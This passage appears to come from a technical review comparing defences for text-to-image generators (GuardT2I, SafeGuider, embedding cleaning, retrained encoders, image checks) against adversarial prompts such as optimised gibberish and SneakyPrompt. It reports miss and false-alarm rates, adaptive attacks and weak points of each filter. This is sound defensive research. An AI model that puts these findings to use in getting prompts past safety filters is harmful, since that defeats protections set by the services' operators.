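*Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports an average of 4,736 for one kind of optimised gibberish and 505 for I2P, a collection of prompts that people wrote and posted online and that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A threshold between the two should catch most of the gibberish. But a separate gibberish detector flagged 51% of the I2P prompts. It might also flag harmless prompts, because many people write lists of keywords ("castle, fog, oil painting, artstation") that don't resemble normal sentences. The 51% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen to ordinary users, since I2P isn't a sample of harmless prompts.

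Averaging also makes it hard to spot a single strange word. If a prompt has ten ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 50 each, and a made-up word adds six tokens at 1 in 5,000 each, the prompt's perplexity is only about 280. A filter could check the least likely part of the prompt instead, but then the Latin name of a beetle would probably stand out as much as "farpapmaripterling" does.

### Translating the embedding back into words

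A generator can draw a bird from gibberish only if the prompt's embedding contains information about birds. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) use this to find out how the generator interprets a prompt. They added layers to a language model to receive the embedding from Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, and trained the model to turn that embedding back into plain text.

The training used 10 million captions. For each caption, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$ and embedding $e$, the model learned to reduce

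$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1};e)$$

where $y_0$ is a start marker. This sum is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Yang and colleagues didn't filter the captions, so the model also learned words for forbidden subjects, but they gave it no attack prompts. Harmless captions come back almost unchanged. A prompt for a rose pattern with many different flowers, for instance, came back with "and roses" added.

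GuardT2I then checks the translation for any of 25 forbidden words and measures how similar the translation is to the original prompt. If the similarity is low, it blocks the prompt. On a service that bans birds, the word list would catch "uccoisegeljaros" if the translation contained "birds".

The similarity check works almost as well alone as it does combined with the word list. Yang and colleagues measured how often each check ranked a random attack prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Over four sets of prompts, the word list averaged 60%, the similarity check 95%, and the two together 96%.

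The similarity check is a problem for people who type harmless nonsense. Suppose a service allows rabbits and somebody types "coniglapkaninc". If the translation is "a rabbit", it doesn't match the prompt, so the check may well treat the word as an attack. A better translation wouldn't help, because the mismatch comes from the made-up word itself.

When Yang and colleagues set GuardT2I's threshold to catch 95% of the prompts in each of six attack sets, it flagged between 0.35% and 42% of harmless prompts, with an average of 19%. Both extremes came from sets of optimised gibberish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rare terms sometimes cause false alarms, but consider these less harmful because the generator struggles to draw such things. Generators don't always struggle with rare terms, however. In Fraser's experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew "gopis" with perfect consistency.

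The system doesn't make users wait longer, because it takes about 0.06 seconds and runs alongside the generator, which needed about 18 seconds per picture on the same hardware. Yang and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. At most 16% of the attackers' attempts succeeded, or 24% when they searched for twice as long.

### Classifying the embedding

SafeGuider, the filter that Qi and colleagues built, skips the translation and classifies the embedding directly. It uses the end-of-text token, which gathers information from the whole prompt. Before building the filter, they compared these embeddings for ordinary captions, fluent harmful prompts and optimised gibberish, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In its usual squared form, for two sets $X$ and $Y$, it is

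$$D(X,Y)=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $k$ is a similarity score and the bars stand for averages. If prompts have an average similarity of 0.6 within the first set, 0.7 within the second and 0.15 between the two, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.0. Two sets with the same distribution give 0.

| Sets compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Captions and fluent harmful prompts | 0.496 |
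| Captions and optimised gibberish | 0.993 |
| Fluent harmful prompts and optimised gibberish | 1.000 |

The gibberish is therefore easy to separate from captions. But it is just as far from the fluent harmful prompts, which is odd if its embeddings mainly reflect a harmful subject. Part of the distance may come from differences in subject, since the gibberish was mainly sexual and the fluent prompts covered seven kinds of harm. It may also arise because the end-of-text embedding reflects how strange a prompt is as well as its subject.

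SafeGuider's classifier is a small three-layer network that turns the 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. It flags any prompt that scores 0.5 or less. Qi and colleagues assembled 9,275 captions, 8,585 fluent harmful prompts and 2,000 gibberish prompts, and trained the network on about four-fifths of them.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it tries deleting different tokens until the score is high enough and the embedding still resembles the original. The generator then draws what is left. In the pictures for the three gibberish sets, this removed 82% to 93% of the explicit content. Some remained even though the classifier had flagged nearly all the prompts, because SafeGuider edits flagged prompts, whereas refusing them would have produced no pictures.

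### How the filters compare

Qi and colleagues tested seven filters on sexual prompts and on two sets of harmless captions. The table shows the share of sexual prompts each filter missed and the share of captions it flagged. Ranges cover the results across the sets in each group.

| Filter | Fluent prompts missed | SneakyPrompt missed | Optimised gibberish missed | Harmless captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
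| OpenAI's moderation tool | 91–97% | 33% | 26–70% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderator | 82–83% | 19% | 2–35% | 0.2–2% |
| Amazon's AWS Comprehend | 85–86% | 24% | 13–63% | 1–4% |
| NSFW Text Classifier (open source) | 25–38% | 7% | 2–15% | 29–35% |
| GuardT2I | 25–26% | 7% | 1–18% | 48–73% |
| Stable Diffusion's picture check | 40–65% | 36% | 7–53% | 0.6–2% |
| SafeGuider | 2–5% | 3% | 0–1% | 0.2–0.7% |

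OpenAI's tool missed 97% of the prompts in one fluent set. It judges only the text, and a prompt that only hints at its subject may contain little that is objectionable. SafeGuider missed about 1% or less of each gibberish set. The percentages are consistent with it missing four of 356 prompts, none of 243 and one of 218. The first set came from the same source as its training data, but the other two came from different search programs, so SafeGuider hadn't just learned to recognize one program's output.

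SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for replacements for the risky words in a prompt, has its own column because researchers disagree on how to classify it. Qi and colleagues file it under word substitution, together with euphemisms, while the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark files it under pseudowords (made-up words). *AEIOU* (2024) groups it with other searches for alternative wordings. A reader who compares "word substitution" in one study with "made-up words" in another could therefore be comparing the same attack unknowingly. The text filters other than SafeGuider miss SneakyPrompt at rates closer to those for gibberish than to those for fluent prompts.

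*AEIOU* warns that a defence that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found five defences that dealt with both disguised and openly harmful prompts, but these mainly addressed random noise words and overlooked other disguises.

In a test by Qi and colleagues, a rival team, GuardT2I let through only 27% of the harmless captions in one set and 52% in the other. It missed 1% to 25% of the prompts from five attack sources. Yang and colleagues, who developed GuardT2I, set its threshold to allow 5% false alarms and found that it missed 3% to 26% of the prompts from the same five sources. The two teams roughly agree on how many attack prompts GuardT2I catches, but differ about tenfold on how many harmless prompts it blocks.

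The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of this difference. GuardT2I should translate captions more accurately when they resemble its training captions, and every inaccuracy lowers its similarity score. The teams may also have used different settings. Someone choosing a filter would do better to test it on their own users' prompts than to rely on either figure.

### Other generators and determined attackers

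Qi and colleagues also tried SafeGuider on FLUX.1. They kept the existing classifier for its CLIP encoder and trained a new one for T5. The table shows how often sexual prompts succeeded with and without SafeGuider.

| Generator | Prompts | Without SafeGuider | With SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | fluent | 60% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | gibberish | 92% | about 0% |
| FLUX.1 | fluent | 65% | 6% |
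| FLUX.1 | gibberish | 96% | 0.4% |

On FLUX.1, images for harmless captions scored the same with and without SafeGuider, both for matching the caption and for visual quality. The method therefore works with more than one encoder, but each new kind of encoder requires training a new classifier.

In another test, attackers who knew both the generator and the filter raised their success rate from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. Prompts that got past the classifier tended to lose their harmful subject, so the pictures were often harmless. However, Qi and colleagues designed these attacks on their own filter, and outsiders might find better ones.

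### Does SafeGuider detect harm or strangeness?

In SafeGuider's training data, all the gibberish was labeled "harmful" and all the harmless examples were captions. A network trained this way could learn to flag anything that doesn't look like a caption. Such a network would still catch nearly all the gibberish in the tests and pass nearly all the captions.

The gibberish may also be easier to recognise than the name suggests. A sample that Qi and colleagues print from their training data contains plain English words for nudity. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) describes the program that produced the data as avoiding sensitive words, but it evidently misses some. A classifier can learn to react to such words without interpreting the nonsense around them.

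The FLUX.1 results support the same conclusion. A program that searches with CLIP produced the gibberish in that test, yet it worked 96% of the time on FLUX.1, which also relies on T5. Readable sexual words should work with both encoders, but an accidental match in CLIP could affect FLUX.1 only through CLIP's summary of the prompt.

There is also a hint, as in Liu and colleagues' test, that strange wording alone can set off a filter. On harmful subjects other than sex, the open-source NSFW Text Classifier missed 48% of one set of fluent prompts but almost none of the gibberish. However, it also flagged about a third of the harmless captions, so it may just flag too much.

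SafeGuider's false-alarm rates of 0.70% and 0.15% come from tests on two collections of fluent English captions. One of them, Conceptual Captions, replaces most names with general terms, such as "actor" for a particular actor. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how SafeGuider handles names, typing errors, mixed languages or harmless made-up words, which are what a detector that flags strange text would get wrong.

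Harmless nonsense would be a useful control here too. Someone could test SafeGuider on Fraser's nonsense strings, Millière's made-up butterfly words and village names, a list of real surnames, and a few hundred prompts that mix languages. The closest match to the harmful gibberish would be gibberish optimised for harmless subjects, such as teapots. The search programs used for prompt recovery can produce any amount of it.

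When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it deletes some of the tokens, and the generator still draws a picture. This is why Qi and colleagues report that harmless captions led to a picture 100% of the time. A user whose harmless prompt was flagged might therefore not notice. If the prompt was "coniglapkaninc", SafeGuider could delete the tokens that make the generator draw a rabbit. The user would get some other picture and might blame the generator.

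### Cleaning the embedding

A defence can also change the embedding of every prompt, removing only the harmful part. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, do this with two small networks placed after the text encoder. For each token, one network estimates which part of the embedding to remove, $h$, and the other gives a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for how harmful the token is. The cleaned embedding is

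$$e'=e-\alpha\,s\,h$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. A service can raise it for users who often break the rules, for example.

Too much cleaning can change a prompt's meaning. Suppose "bird" is at (3, 4), "bicycle" is at (4, −3), and a made-up word is at (5, 5), which has a similarity of 0.99 to "bird". If the part to remove is (0, 4) and the score is 0.9, a strength of 1 moves the word to (5, 1.4) and lowers its similarity to "bird" to 0.79. A strength of 2 moves it to (5, −2.2), where its similarity is 0.23 to "bird" and 0.97 to "bicycle".

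To train the networks, Qiu and colleagues inserted words for forbidden subjects into random strings of tokens, then paired each string with a copy that used acceptable words instead. A service that bans birds, for example, could replace "bird" with "animal". The networks learned to make the cleaned embeddings of both versions similar. Random strings worked better than meaningful sentences, probably because they covered a wider range of contexts.

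This part of the training doesn't directly protect harmless nonsense, even though most of the random tokens have nothing to do with the forbidden subject. It cleans both versions before comparing them, so it doesn't penalise a change that affects the harmless tokens equally in both. Only a second part of the training, which uses ordinary captions, directly teaches the networks to leave harmless prompts alone. Qiu and colleagues' method, like SafeGuider, therefore relies on captions for this.

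Hu and colleagues instead retrain the text encoder itself, using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts. The aim is to make

$$L_{\text{safe}}-\lambda L_{\text{unsafe}}$$

as small as possible. The first term measures how far the embeddings of safe prompts move from their old positions, and the second does the same for unsafe ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the new encoder keeps safe prompts near their old positions and turns unsafe ones in a different direction.

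In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this removed 98.4% of the exposed body parts from pictures made with SneakyPrompt, and 99.2% and 100% from pictures made with two kinds of optimised gibberish. On five other generators, the figures for these attacks ranged from 91% to almost 100%. The tests covered only nudity.

The new encoder causes no refusals, but it somewhat changes the pictures users get from harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues made pictures from the same prompts and seeds with the old and new encoders and measured the visible difference, where 0 means identical. The average was about 0.21, compared with 0.50 to 0.67 for six other methods that alter the generator.

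One of the three harmless test sets came from Civitai instead of a caption collection, and its pictures changed no more than those from the other two. This set is a more realistic test because people wrote its prompts for image generators, but it doesn't test made-up words or names separately. Anyone who downloads the generator's weights can presumably put the original encoder back.

### Checking the finished picture

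According to Qiu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's picture check compares the picture's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of 17 explicit concepts. If any similarity is above a threshold, the user gets a black image.

In the comparison of filters, this picture check missed 7% to 53% of the sexual gibberish prompts. Its real miss rate could be lower, because Qi and colleagues counted every prompt that got past a filter as a miss, even if the picture turned out harmless, and the check should let harmless pictures through. Its narrow focus is a more definite weakness. It missed 94% of the gibberish prompts for harmful subjects other than sex, since the 17 concepts don't cover most of those subjects.

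Checking the picture takes only about 0.13 seconds, but the generator has to finish the picture first. Yang and colleagues measured refusals as about 300 times slower this way than with GuardT2I. The service pays for the computing time, and a user whose picture is blocked by mistake waits 18 seconds for a black image.

A filter that checks the generated image is probably the safest kind for people who type harmless nonsense. If "crashax" produces a dune buggy, the filter checks only the picture and treats it as it would if the user had typed "dune buggy".
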